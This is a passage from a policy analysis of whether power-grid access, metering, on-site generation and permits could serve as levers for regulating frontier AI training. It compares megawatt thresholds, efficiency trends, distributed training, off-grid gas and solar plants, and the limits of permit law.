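Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites an internal OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. A 16 MW training run would have used about 1% of that. Halving Anthropic's power would therefore not have prevented such a run, but it would have forced the company to choose between serving customers and running the experiments that improve its next model. Cutting power may be useful to governments that want to slow the whole research process, but it is a poor way to prevent one dangerous training run.

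This could change for the largest training runs. EPRI estimates that they drew 100 to 150 MW each in 2025, up from 22 MW for GPT-4, and projects that they will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. If the largest runs reach that scale, a gigawatt rule will cover them. However, EPRI made its projection before Anthropic disclosed how little compute it was using, and a rule that covers only the largest runs gives developers a reason to train more efficiently.

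### Why a fixed megawatt line weakens

Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and EPRI assumes a range of 33% to 52%. At 40%, a site that stays just under 100 MW and keeps replacing its chips can do about twice as much computing after two years and more than five times as much after five. To hold the permitted computing constant, a regulator would have to lower a 100 MW threshold to 71 MW after one year, 51 MW after two and 19 MW after five.

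OpenAI's power per H100-equivalent chip also fell, from about 1.9 kilowatts in 2023 to 1.1 in 2025. Epoch converts the company's 0.2 GW in 2023 into the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips, and its 1.9 GW in 2025 into about 1.7 million.

Better training methods further reduce the power needed for a given capability. Even at the low end of Barnett's range, the saving is threefold each year. Combined with the 40% annual gain in hardware efficiency, this means a capability that takes 100 MW this year would take about 24 MW next year and 6 MW the year after.

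Only operators who can buy new chips benefit from the hardware gain. A Chinese site that depends on Huawei's less efficient systems gets less than half as much computing from the same power. A regulator who doesn't know which chips a site contains could therefore misjudge its computing by a factor of two or more, before accounting for utilisation.

The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch, so a megawatt threshold that covered only a few projects when a legislature wrote it may soon cover much of the industry. Heim and Koessler describe a similar tension for compute thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but as computing becomes cheaper, more small developers cross it and oversight becomes more expensive. They recommend using a threshold only to identify models for regulators to examine, and deciding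 on restrictions after that examination. The same advice suits a megawatt threshold, since power is a cruder measure than a count of operations.

### Splitting a run across sites

A developer can also avoid a per-site threshold by training one model in several places. To test how far this could go, Epoch designed a 10 GW training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated fibre-optic cable would link the sites in a ring.

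Every site keeps a full copy of the model. For each batch of training data, a site processes its own share in a little under five seconds, then works out how that share would change the model. The sites exchange these proposed changes around the ring, combine them and apply the same update to every copy before starting the next batch. Each exchange involves a lot of data because the hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, but with enough cable it would take only about 220 milliseconds.

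Even if the chips sat idle during the exchanges, the run would take at most 105 days, compared with 100 days at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Together the 23 sites would form a cluster far larger than any that exists today, but a rule for sites above 1 GW would cover none of them, while a threshold of 100 MW would cover them all.

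Developers have commercial reasons to split a training run across several sites, even if they aren't trying to avoid regulation. Epoch reports that grid connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months to process, and utilities prefer to spread the risk of a customer's failure across several smaller contracts. Google and OpenAI have already trained frontier models across multiple data centers (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025). Epoch nevertheless expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get them, because splitting a run adds engineering problems and points of failure.

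A regulator can respond to such splitting by adding up all the sites that one company owns or rents. Each site would still be large, and the thousands of kilometres of new cable would need their own permits. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider fears about decentralized training overstated because, although there may be more data centers to watch, only around a dozen companies own them.

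The answer works less well for small runs. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough computing to report. Newer training methods let each site work alone for long periods and can reduce communication between sites by a factor of 500. Contributors on several continents trained INTELLECT-1 over ordinary internet connections, synchronising only once every 38 minutes. An observer monitoring network traffic would find little, and a developer could lengthen the interval further to hide the pattern.

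Training is less efficient when sites work apart for so long. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. At the time of that study, the largest models trained over the internet had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth as many as the largest conventional runs. Epoch doesn't expect such models to catch up with the frontier this decade.

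A regulator may care more about a fixed level of capability than about the frontier. The largest active network Epoch found could perform about 8 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, close to the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic now recommends. The scale of these projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and if that continued, they would pass 10^26 operations in 2027. That growth may well slow, since volunteers and small companies have to find the chips. But no electricity meter would reveal such a run, because its power use would be spread thinly over many buildings in several countries.

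### Checking declared chips against the meter

Power data works better as a check on other information. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 GB200 chips. At full load they should draw about 27 MW, including cooling. If the meter shows 45 MW, the operator has to explain the other 18 MW, which could supply 6,600 more chips. Power data can therefore help track chips, since even a smuggled chip with no paperwork needs power to run.

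A low reading proves much less than a high one. If the meter shows 15 MW, some of the declared chips may be missing or idle. Metering is therefore better at finding undeclared chips than at confirming that declared ones are still there.

Power use also gives only an imprecise estimate of a site's computing. Epoch's estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI has a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, even though OpenAI disclosed its power capacity and Epoch knows roughly which chips it used. (A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending and plausible rental prices, was broadly similar.) Inspectors who could identify the chips and meter the servers separately from the cooling would get a more precise estimate. But on a 1 GW site, even a 5% error amounts to 50 MW, enough for three training runs of 10^26 operations each.

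Proposals for verifying international AI agreements generally give power data a supporting role. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists energy monitoring among ten methods and groups it with those that need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Such monitoring could point inspectors to an undeclared data center, which they would then have to examine by other means. Small training runs could undermine this approach. backslashN worries about Plan A, a proposal that would let developers publish their algorithmic advances because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a 16 MW cluster is large enough, governments would have many more clusters to find.

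In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log every workload, with the chips it ran on, the hours it took and its purpose. The logs would be used to verify that a company has moved computing from capabilities research to other uses. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without an agreement to make this shift and 20% with one. The electricity bill could be the same in both cases. A meter could still help by showing whether the logged hours account for all the power the site consumed.

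Dean and Larsen think companies under pressure could too easily falsify simple logs, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with 1.4 GW, that is 84 MW. Anthropic has begun publishing how it allocates its compute, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data, which could let them answer questions that metering can't.

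### What the meter mixes together

Training and inference run on the same chips, but their power use differs somewhat. According to Epoch, training draws fairly predictable power, while inference and research workloads fluctuate far more. Frequent meter readings might therefore give some indication of what a site is doing. But an operator could disguise the pattern by running other work at the same time, and reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to tell apart anyway.

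In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer trains it on the best ones, so much of the computing is inference. When developers improved the model INTELLECT-2 this way, producing the answers took four times as much compute as training on them. From outside the building, this work could look much like serving customers. It can also make a large difference to a model's capabilities. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

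A site's power use also doesn't show who is using its chips. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to Anthropic. The chips and the building stayed the same, so the utility's records would show little sign of the change in user.

False positives are also common. Epoch estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google devotes about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and recommendation systems took about half of Meta's in mid-2025, by outside estimates. AI servers account for only about a third of data center power demand, according to TrendForce. Even a load of more than a gigawatt may come from something other than computing, such as Bahrain's aluminium smelter, which draws 1.6 GW.

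Most of these cases are easy to resolve once someone asks. A smelter is easy to tell from a data center, and a cloud company can show its contracts. But each inquiry takes time, and the number of inquiries grows quickly as the threshold falls.

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy consumption, water use, server capacity and data traffic each year, though for energy policy rather than AI oversight. Three GB200 racks with their networking stay just below 500 kilowatts, and a fourth would exceed it. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover a 10^25 run at a single site. To keep each site below the threshold, a developer would have to split a 10^26 run across about 27 sites, or perhaps 60 if the efficiency loss that Epoch describes kept growing with the number of sites.

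The European data would be of limited use for finding such a run. Operators report once a year, after the fact, and they don't have to list their AI chips or say what they trained. The public database gives only combined totals, and data centers that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. Still, a data center that generates its own power has to report even if it has no grid connection. A regulator could build on this reporting duty by requiring chip counts and more frequent readings.

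### Records of a site off the grid

When a site leaves the grid completely, the utility's records of it end, and in the United States it may also drop out of federal statistics. Form EIA-860, the government survey from which Epoch drew its list of spare power plants, has covered only generators at facilities connected to the grid.

When a site generates its own power, its air permit application can indicate how much computing it will hold. The developer generally has to file the application before construction, and it usually lists the number of turbines or engines, their size and the hours they may run. Installed capacity overstates the site's computing, because a site that depends on its own generators needs spares in case one fails. A permit for 150 MW may mean a data center of 100 MW, but the figure is good enough for a regulator who wants an upper limit.

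Turbine orders can reveal a project even earlier, since manufacturers need to know the size and delivery date well in advance. But these contracts are private, so a regulator would need a reporting requirement to see them all. Fuel deliveries are the closest substitute for the meter. A plant that turns 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 650,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day to produce 100 MW, so the gas supplier's records would show roughly how much power the site was using.

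A gigawatt-scale off-grid power plant is also hard to hide. Its turbines, exhaust stacks and hot gases are visible from the air, and Epoch notes that it would need major infrastructure such as a large gas pipeline. By contrast, a 16 MW site needs only half a dozen gas engines of about 3 MW each, which look much like a factory's generators from above.

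## How developers replace the grid

A developer that cannot get a grid connection can build a power plant beside its data center. This on-site power usually costs more than grid electricity but can be available years earlier, and AI developers generally care more about speed than price. By mid-2026, American developers had plans for about 90 GW of on-site power, but only about 2 GW was running.

### Price and delay

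An AI data center drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh), which cost about $440 million at $50 per MWh. *Bypassing the Grid*, an inventory of on-site power by Michael Thomas of the data company Cleanview, estimates that such a data center brings in $10–12 billion a year. In 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, or $11.6 billion per gigawatt per year, which supports that estimate. Electricity therefore costs only about 4% of revenue.

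If the price of power doubled for a year, the operator would lose about as much as if it had opened two weeks late. A surcharge would have to reach about $1,250 per MWh, or 25 times the original price, to take all of the revenue at the middle of Thomas's range. But a surcharge of about $125 per MWh would wipe out the profit of a cloud company that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, unless it raised its rents. Its customers are short of computing, so they would probably pay the higher rents.

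Lost revenue overstates the cost of a delay for a developer that has not yet bought its chips, because it still has the money it would have spent on them. A delay costs a developer more if its chips are already in storage. Latitude Media notes that AI chips typically move to less demanding work or to the second-hand market after three to five years, so a year without power uses up much of the time when they are most valuable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November 2025 that he might have chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in.

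Companies that sell access to their own models have even more to lose. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, estimates that a gigawatt of inference can earn $100 billion a year, while a power plant for a 1 GW off-grid site costs about $5 billion. At that rate, revenue would cover the cost of the plant in less than three weeks. The estimate assumes that all the chips serve paying customers, but OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025. Even at the $11 billion a year a cloud company earns, the plant costs less than six months of revenue, excluding fuel.

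An energy control therefore works mainly through delay. Refusing a grid connection delays the developer by however long it takes to get power from somewhere else.

### Whether AI faces a shortage of power

The price calculation supports the view of Anson Ho and his colleagues at Epoch AI that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. AI developers can outbid almost anyone else for generators, fuel or spare grid capacity.

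Developers also have a good deal of capacity to bid for. Utilities build a grid for the hottest afternoon or the coldest night of the year, so it has more supply than it needs most of the time, as Hyperdimensional's *out of thin air* points out. In Texas, 42% of the grid's capacity went unused for half of 2024, according to Works in Progress. Natural gas is plentiful too. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that the new demand will require 10% to 20% more American gas production. It considers this increase technically feasible and the main obstacles institutional and regulatory.

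The replies mostly concern the public grid. Fortune (2026) reports that NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, expects summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW in ten years, 69% more growth than it projected a year earlier. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that American data centers will add 21 GW of demand in 2026, while the grid gains only about 15 GW a year of capacity it can rely on at peak times. The paper projects that spare capacity, beyond the reserves that grid operators must hold, will run out by 2027. Morales reports a similar warning from the IEA that power production and distribution are barely keeping up. The agency counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 GW.

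The problem looks worse over a longer horizon. In *AI is going to run out of power* (2026), Kirsten Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, starts from projections that American AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. If they grew tenfold again by 2035, they would need 500 GW, which is more electricity than all American customers buy today. Developers would have to add an average of 90 GW a year after 2030. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, two of the three largest makers of gas turbines, together plan to produce about 54 GW a year for the whole world. Horton's figure is an extrapolation, and growth may well slow first, although CSIS argues that sudden efficiency gains, such as DeepSeek's, won't change the long-term direction.

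These replies don't really refute Epoch's conclusion, at least for the next few years. A grid can run short while its richest customers still get power, either by outbidding others or by using off-grid sources. This doesn't help a regulator, because a general shortage delays universities and small companies more than the frontier developers that an energy control would target.

### Why developers leave the queue

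Before a grid operator connects a new power plant or a very large customer, it has to check that its lines can carry the load. It simulates the hours of highest demand, works out which upgrades the project requires, and quotes a price. American operators have mostly handled requests in order of arrival and charged little for them, so developers often file several for one project. Works in Progress reports that developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they filed since 2000.

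When a project withdraws, the upgrades other projects need can change, so the grid operator may have to repeat its studies. The median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centers wait in a separate but similar queue. In Texas, large customers had requested about 226 GW by November 2025, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024, according to Thomas. The record demand on the Texas grid is about 86 GW.

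A project that reaches the front of the queue may still have to wait for equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that lead times for gas turbines, and for the transformers that connect generators to transmission lines, have grown from about 18 months to three or four years. A utility may promise a data center 500 MW for 2027 and later change the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

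The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers in March 2023 to study about 30 GW of expected demand. Much of that demand was speculative. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that by mid-2024 the utility had requests for 35 GW, and that developers behind 68% of them did not control the land they proposed to build on. AEP Ohio ended the pause in July 2025. New data centers now have to pay for at least 85% of their requested capacity for 12 years, even if they use less.

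Some developers in the area built their own power plants. Meta and the data center company EdgeConneX had 736 MW of gas generation under construction near Columbus in mid-2026, about two-thirds of the on-site generation under construction in the country. The pause was one cause, along with a nearby gas field and an Ohio law that prevents the utility from building power plants. Still, the case suggests that when a utility refuses everyone, developers with enough money may stay where they are and generate their own power.

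### Engines, turbines and fuel cells

A site with on-site power may still be connected to the grid. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of its own generators and a grid connection that can supply at most 250 MW. Other sites have no connection. In the most common plan, generators power the site until the grid connection is ready and then become the backup. xAI did this at its Colossus data center in Memphis, which could draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024 and ran largely on 422 MW of gas turbines.

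Works in Progress considers off-grid power temporary for this reason, and Amazon's cloud business told Latitude Media that it wants to return to the grid. However, a site that generated its own power while waiting for a grid connection still owns a working power plant after it connects, and it could restart its generators if the utility later threatened to disconnect it.

Developers choose between several kinds of generator, nearly all of which burn natural gas. The figures below date from late 2025 and come mostly from Pandey and colleagues. Prices include installation.

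| Generator | Size of one unit | Lead time | Cost per kilowatt | Main makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-mounted turbines and engines | 3–35 MW | Days or weeks, if a unit is free | Often rented | GE Vernova, Caterpillar, Jenbacher |
| Aircraft-derived turbines | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 | GE Vernova, Mitsubishi Power, Siemens Energy |
| Small industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | Caterpillar, Siemens Energy, Everllence |
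| Piston engines | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | Caterpillar, Jenbacher, Wärtsilä, Bergen |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | Weeks to install | $3,000–4,000 | Bloom Energy |

Truck-mounted generators are the fastest way to replace the grid. xAI began bringing them to Memphis in June 2024 and had its first cluster running by early September. GE Vernova says it can install its 35 MW trailer-mounted turbine in 14 days. It has shipped just over 350 of these, or about 12 GW, so the world's stock of them would cover only a small part of what American developers are planning.

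An aircraft-derived turbine is a jet engine fixed to the ground with a generator on its shaft. It can go from cold to full power in five to ten minutes, so it can later serve as backup. Installation takes two to four weeks, but the factories have long backlogs. ProEnergy avoids the wait by rebuilding engines from old Boeing 747s into 50 MW units. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet and had never sold a generator, took a $1.25 billion order for 29 turbines totaling 1.2 GW. It plans to deliver the first in 2027.

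The wait for turbines has since grown longer. By September 2026 the first free production slots were after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and buyers had begun trading earlier ones. One slot sold for 16% above the factory price, or 46% above it including all associated costs, and both premiums are far smaller than a year of lost revenue.

Many developers have turned to piston engines instead, because utilities rarely compete for them. These work like car engines but are much larger, and the bigger models also power ships. Each engine produces only a small share of a large plant's power, so operators have many to maintain. A 2 GW plant needs 400 engines of 5 MW each, and if each one needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, staff have to service about 34 a week. The largest engines can also take up to ten months to install and commission.

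Fuel cells convert gas into electricity without burning it. Oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from the gas, which releases electricity, water and carbon dioxide. Because nothing burns, a fuel cell emits about 92% less nitrogen oxide than a turbine, so developers choose it where air pollution is an obstacle. The cell stacks need replacing after five or six years. Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the orders, was making about 1 GW of fuel cells a year in mid-2026 and aimed to double that by the end of the year. Plans for a single project in New Mexico call for 2.45 GW.

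The most efficient gas power stations use turbines of around 400 MW each and recover heat from the exhaust to make more electricity. These stations are a poor fit for developers who need power quickly, because some buyers have to wait until the early 2030s for a turbine and construction takes about two more years. Thomas found only one on-site project that planned to use this type of station.

### Solar power and batteries

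Solar panels with batteries need no gas. Crusoe, a data center developer, and Redwood Materials, a battery recycling company, have run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, this way since June 2025. It has 12 MW of panels and 63 MWh of used electric car batteries, with the grid as backup. Over seven months it had power 99.2% of the time. That is equivalent to about 70 hours of interruption a year, compared with about six hours for the average American grid connection.

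A constant 1 GW load needs at least 4 GW of solar panels, because even in a sunny region panels produce only about a quarter of their rated output on average. Supplying that load through 14 hours without useful sunlight takes 14,000 MWh of batteries, more than 200 times the amount at Sparks. At rough American prices of $1 per watt for panels and $250 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the equipment would cost $7.5 billion, and covering cloudy weeks would cost more. That is more than a gas plant costs to build, but a solar plant has no fuel to buy. A solar farm usually takes a year or two to build. Chinese companies make more than 80% of the world's panels and most of its lithium batteries.

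Short circuits are a less obvious problem. When one happens, turbines and engines briefly produce five to ten times their normal current, which trips the circuit breakers. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells produce only 1.2 to 2 times their normal current, so an off-grid site that depends on them needs extra machinery to protect against short circuits.

### Matching the grid's reliability

Generators alone cannot fully replace a grid, because when thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, a site's demand can change faster than an engine or turbine can follow. At Colossus, power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which put damaging stress on the turbine shafts. xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings. Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, told investors in July that battery capacity averages half of gas capacity across its data center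 customers.

An off-grid site also needs spare generators. In Shackelford County, Texas, a campus with 1.4 GW of computing equipment will have 2.3 GW of piston engines. Most of the difference covers cooling on the hottest days, and 10% to 17% is there in case engines fail.

Developers can save money by accepting more interruptions. A training run can save its progress and resume after a power cut, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI data centers aim to be available only 99% of the time, which allows more than 80 hours of downtime a year. This tolerance for downtime makes the grid easier to replace, and it also means brief curtailments would do these sites little harm.

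### Orders, plans and working plants

Thomas found 59 American data centers whose developers plan to generate their own power. These make up more than a quarter of the country's planned data center capacity. His company traced them through permits, company filings and press releases, then checked their progress on satellite images. Developers had announced 92% of the 59 centers' capacity since the start of 2025.

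| Status of on-site generation, mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |

xAI's two Colossus sites have 1.5 GW of the operating capacity, so three-quarters of the American experience with on-site power at this scale comes from a single company. The construction figure is low partly because it counts only generators. Data centers that were themselves visibly under construction planned to have about 7.8 GW.

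By September 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter. The buyers include the companies that an AI regulator would most want to reach. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW in 2026, and Anthropic's main campus in Texas will have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. OpenAI was about to start operating the campus in Shackelford County.

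An order is better evidence than a press release, but it doesn't guarantee a working plant. Holbrook and colleagues report that speculators have paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them, and that some firm orders have come back onto the market after projects failed. SemiAnalysis and Cleanview both sell data about this market, so they benefit somewhat if it looks important.

The two companies' forecasts are close for 2026 but differ more for later years. Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW of generation to be running by the end of 2026, and Holbrook and colleagues expect it to supply about 3 GW of computing equipment. Thomas thinks the total at the end of 2027 could be anywhere from 5 to 13 GW, depending on how much permits and pipelines delay the projects. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest a total of more than 40 GW by 2028, with on-site power supplying well over half of new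 American data centers from that year.

Other forecasts are lower, including the IEA's 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation by 2030. Latitude Media cites an October 2025 McKinsey estimate that on-site power will meet 25% to 33% of new demand through 2030, or up to about 33 GW. That estimate predates many of the current orders, so it may be too low. SemiAnalysis's forecast would require capacity to grow more than tenfold in about two years, in an industry already short of transformers and electricians.

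On-site power is thus a proven substitute for the grid at a few hundred megawatts, but largely unproven above a gigawatt. The smaller scale is enough for many purposes, since a training run of 10^26 operations needs only about 16 MW. Two or three of the larger piston engines, including a spare, could supply that.

### Controlling the generators

If developers can replace the grid with generators, a government might try to control generators as it controls chips. This looks possible because parts of the market are concentrated. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries hold about 80% of the market for the largest and most efficient gas turbines. Among the on-site equipment that Thomas found in permits, Caterpillar has 33%, GE Vernova 32%, Bloom 14%, Jenbacher 11% and ProEnergy 4%. These shares give a concentration score of about 2,450, above the American antitrust threshold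 of 1,800.

However, newcomers can enter the market for off-grid generating equipment quickly. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers in 2025 and 22 a year later. Makers of ship engines and jet engines already had most of the necessary skills and factories. Nothing similar has happened in advanced chipmaking. A regulator trying to control generating equipment would have to cover dozens of companies in several countries, and would still face a large second-hand supply. The US Energy Information Administration has estimated that engines from retired military aircraft at one Arizona air base could in theory generate up to 40 GW, though many are probably in poor condition.

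Turbine blades are the closest equivalent to ASML's lithography machines. They must survive extreme heat and speed, so manufacturers cast them from exotic nickel alloys, often as a single crystal. Western production is concentrated in four companies: Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. But these companies also supply the makers of civilian and military jet engines, so a government could hardly restrict them without affecting aviation. A developer could also switch to piston engines, which run at lower temperatures and consist largely of cast iron, steel and aluminium.

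Spare parts may offer more leverage than new machines. Holbrook and colleagues cite a Caterpillar schedule in which an engine needs a partial overhaul after 20,000 hours and a major one after 80,000, which is two and a half years and ten years at 8,000 hours a year. A manufacturer that withheld parts and technicians could therefore gradually degrade an installed plant, whereas a chip needs little from Nvidia once it is running. This would take years, though, and independent workshops service many common engines.

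A generator is also harder to keep away from a particular user, since hospitals, oil fields and factories buy the same models. For example, after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Union banned sales of power equipment there. Siemens then sold four large gas turbines to Technopromexport, a Russian state-owned company, for a plant at Taman in southern Russia. In July 2017 Siemens announced that its customer had moved all four to Crimea in breach of the contract.

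The European Union responded by sanctioning three people and three companies involved. Siemens temporarily halted deliveries of power equipment to Russian state customers and sued in Moscow to get the turbines back, but lost. Two new power stations in Crimea began generating electricity with the turbines in late 2018. Each turbine can produce more than 150 MW and is extremely hard to hide, yet neither Siemens nor the German government could recover them. As with smuggled chips, the main penalty was the loss of future supplies.

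China has more scope than Western governments to restrict some of this equipment. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that, from 8 November, exporters would need licences for high-performance lithium-ion batteries, certain battery materials and the machines that make batteries. After President Trump and President Xi met at the end of October, the ministry suspended the rules until 10 November 2026. The licence requirement takes effect after that date unless China extends the suspension. The suspension did not cover a July 2025 restriction on exporting the technology for making battery cathodes.

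The October rules would not have stopped a data center from buying ordinary storage batteries. They covered finished batteries that hold at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, and the lithium iron phosphate cells in most large storage systems hold less than 200. The rules would mainly have affected companies trying to make batteries outside China. Pandey and colleagues point out that China also restricts exports of yttrium, a metal that turbine blades require. If generating equipment became a point of control over AI, China could use it against American developers at least as easily as the United States could use it against Chinese ones.

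Every large data center, on or off the grid, needs transformers and switchgear to route power around the site, so this equipment is harder to avoid. Holbrook and colleagues think it is becoming a tighter constraint than generators. But factories, hospitals and utilities need it too, and many companies make it. Controls on power equipment could probably delay a project by a year or two while manufacturers have backlogs, but the delay would shrink once they caught up.

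### Ships and satellites

A ship can carry a data center and its generators, avoiding the grid and most rules about land use. In 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics, part of a Turkish group that operates floating power plants, announced plans for a floating data center of 20 to 73 MW. Such ships would still need fuel. A 16 MW training run lasting 100 days would take roughly 6,000 tonnes of liquefied natural gas, less than a tenth of what a large gas carrier holds. A 1 GW ship would burn nearly 4,000 tonnes a day and need a full carrier about every three weeks, and these deliveries would be easy to see and interrupt. The country that registers a ship has legal authority over it, as does any country whose ports it enters.

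Solar panels could power a data center in orbit without fuel. Google is exploring the idea, according to Works in Progress, and plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Supplying 16 MW would take about 47,000 square metres of panels, more than six football pitches, if they convert 25% of sunlight into electricity. The data center would also need large radiators to shed heat. The operator would not have to deal with a utility, gas supplier or local planning authority. It would still have to buy the chips and pay one of the few companies that can put so much hardware into orbit, and that company would need a government licence for the launch.

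## Whether permits and fuel still bind a site that leaves the grid

A data center that generates its own power doesn't need a utility's agreement, but it still needs permission to occupy land, pollute the air, discharge water and bring in fuel. In the United States, getting these permissions can delay a large site by a year or more. They are a weak way to control AI, though, because officials can refuse them only for reasons such as pollution and land use, and developers can move to states with looser requirements.

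### The permits an off-grid site needs

The times below are rough, and several reviews can run at once.

| Decision | Who decides | Grounds for refusal | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | City or county, sometimes a state siting board | Zoning, noise, traffic, harm to neighbours | Weeks to 18 months |
| Air quality | State or local environmental agency | Too much pollution, inadequate controls | Several months to a year for a large plant |
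| Water | State agency, or the Army Corps of Engineers for wetlands | Polluted runoff, damage to wetlands, no right to the water | Weeks for a building site, a year or more for wetlands |
| Interstate gas pipeline | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), plus the owners of land on the route | No public need, environmental harm | One to two years, less for small projects |
| Nuclear reactor | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Reactor safety, security of nuclear material, environmental harm | Several years in the past, 18 months under current targets |

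Local governments make most land-use decisions. If the zoning code already allows data centers on a plot, the developer may need little more than a building permit. If it doesn't, the council or county board has to vote on a change, usually after a public hearing.

The air permit is usually the biggest obstacle for a gas plant. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a developer must get one before starting construction on a major new source of pollution. The developer has to install the best available pollution controls and show that the plant won't push local air pollution past federal limits. State agencies issue most of these permits, and by law they have a year to decide once an application is complete.

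A small plant can avoid this review. In areas that meet federal air standards, the threshold for most engines and simple turbines is 250 tons of a pollutant a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, calculates that 27 of xAI's turbines in Mississippi, with a capacity of at least 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). At that rate, a 16 MW plant, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, would emit about 55 tons and need only a simpler state permit.

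The rules are stricter where air pollution is already too high, as ozone is throughout New Jersey. A major new plant there has to offset its emissions, and its benefits must "significantly outweigh" its environmental and social costs. The benefits test comes closer than the other rules to making regulators consider what a plant is for. But the statute covers only costs that result from the plant's location, construction or modification, so dangers from the AI models it powers would probably not qualify.

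A developer that clears more than an acre needs a permit that requires it to keep contaminated rainwater out of nearby streams. In dry western states, a site that pumps its own water also needs a legal right to it. Engines, fuel cells and closed cooling systems use little water, so a developer that expects trouble over water can often avoid it by choosing them.

FERC decides whether a company may build a pipeline that is part of the interstate gas network. It weighs the public need for the line against the harm to landowners and the environment, and a signed contract with a customer is usually good evidence of need. A state can still stop a line that would violate its water quality standards, as New York did with the Constitution Pipeline in 2016. FERC itself is unlikely to be a major obstacle at present. In October 2026 it proposed an easier approval path for gas projects (Howland, 2026,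 *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*), and in November it voted unanimously to approve a group of large ones.

A reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A May 2025 executive order told the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The NRC can refuse a licence that would endanger public health or "the common defense and security". The second ground concerns the reactor and its nuclear material, not the customer for the electricity, so it does not extend to dangerous AI run on the reactor's power.

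### Refusing a site because of its AI work

None of these grounds lets an official refuse a data center because of the models that will run there. If a state agency denied an air permit out of fear of the AI, even though the plant met every pollution standard, a court would probably overturn the decision, since American courts set aside permit decisions that rest on factors outside the statute. An agency that invented a pollution objection to hide its real reason would run the same risk.

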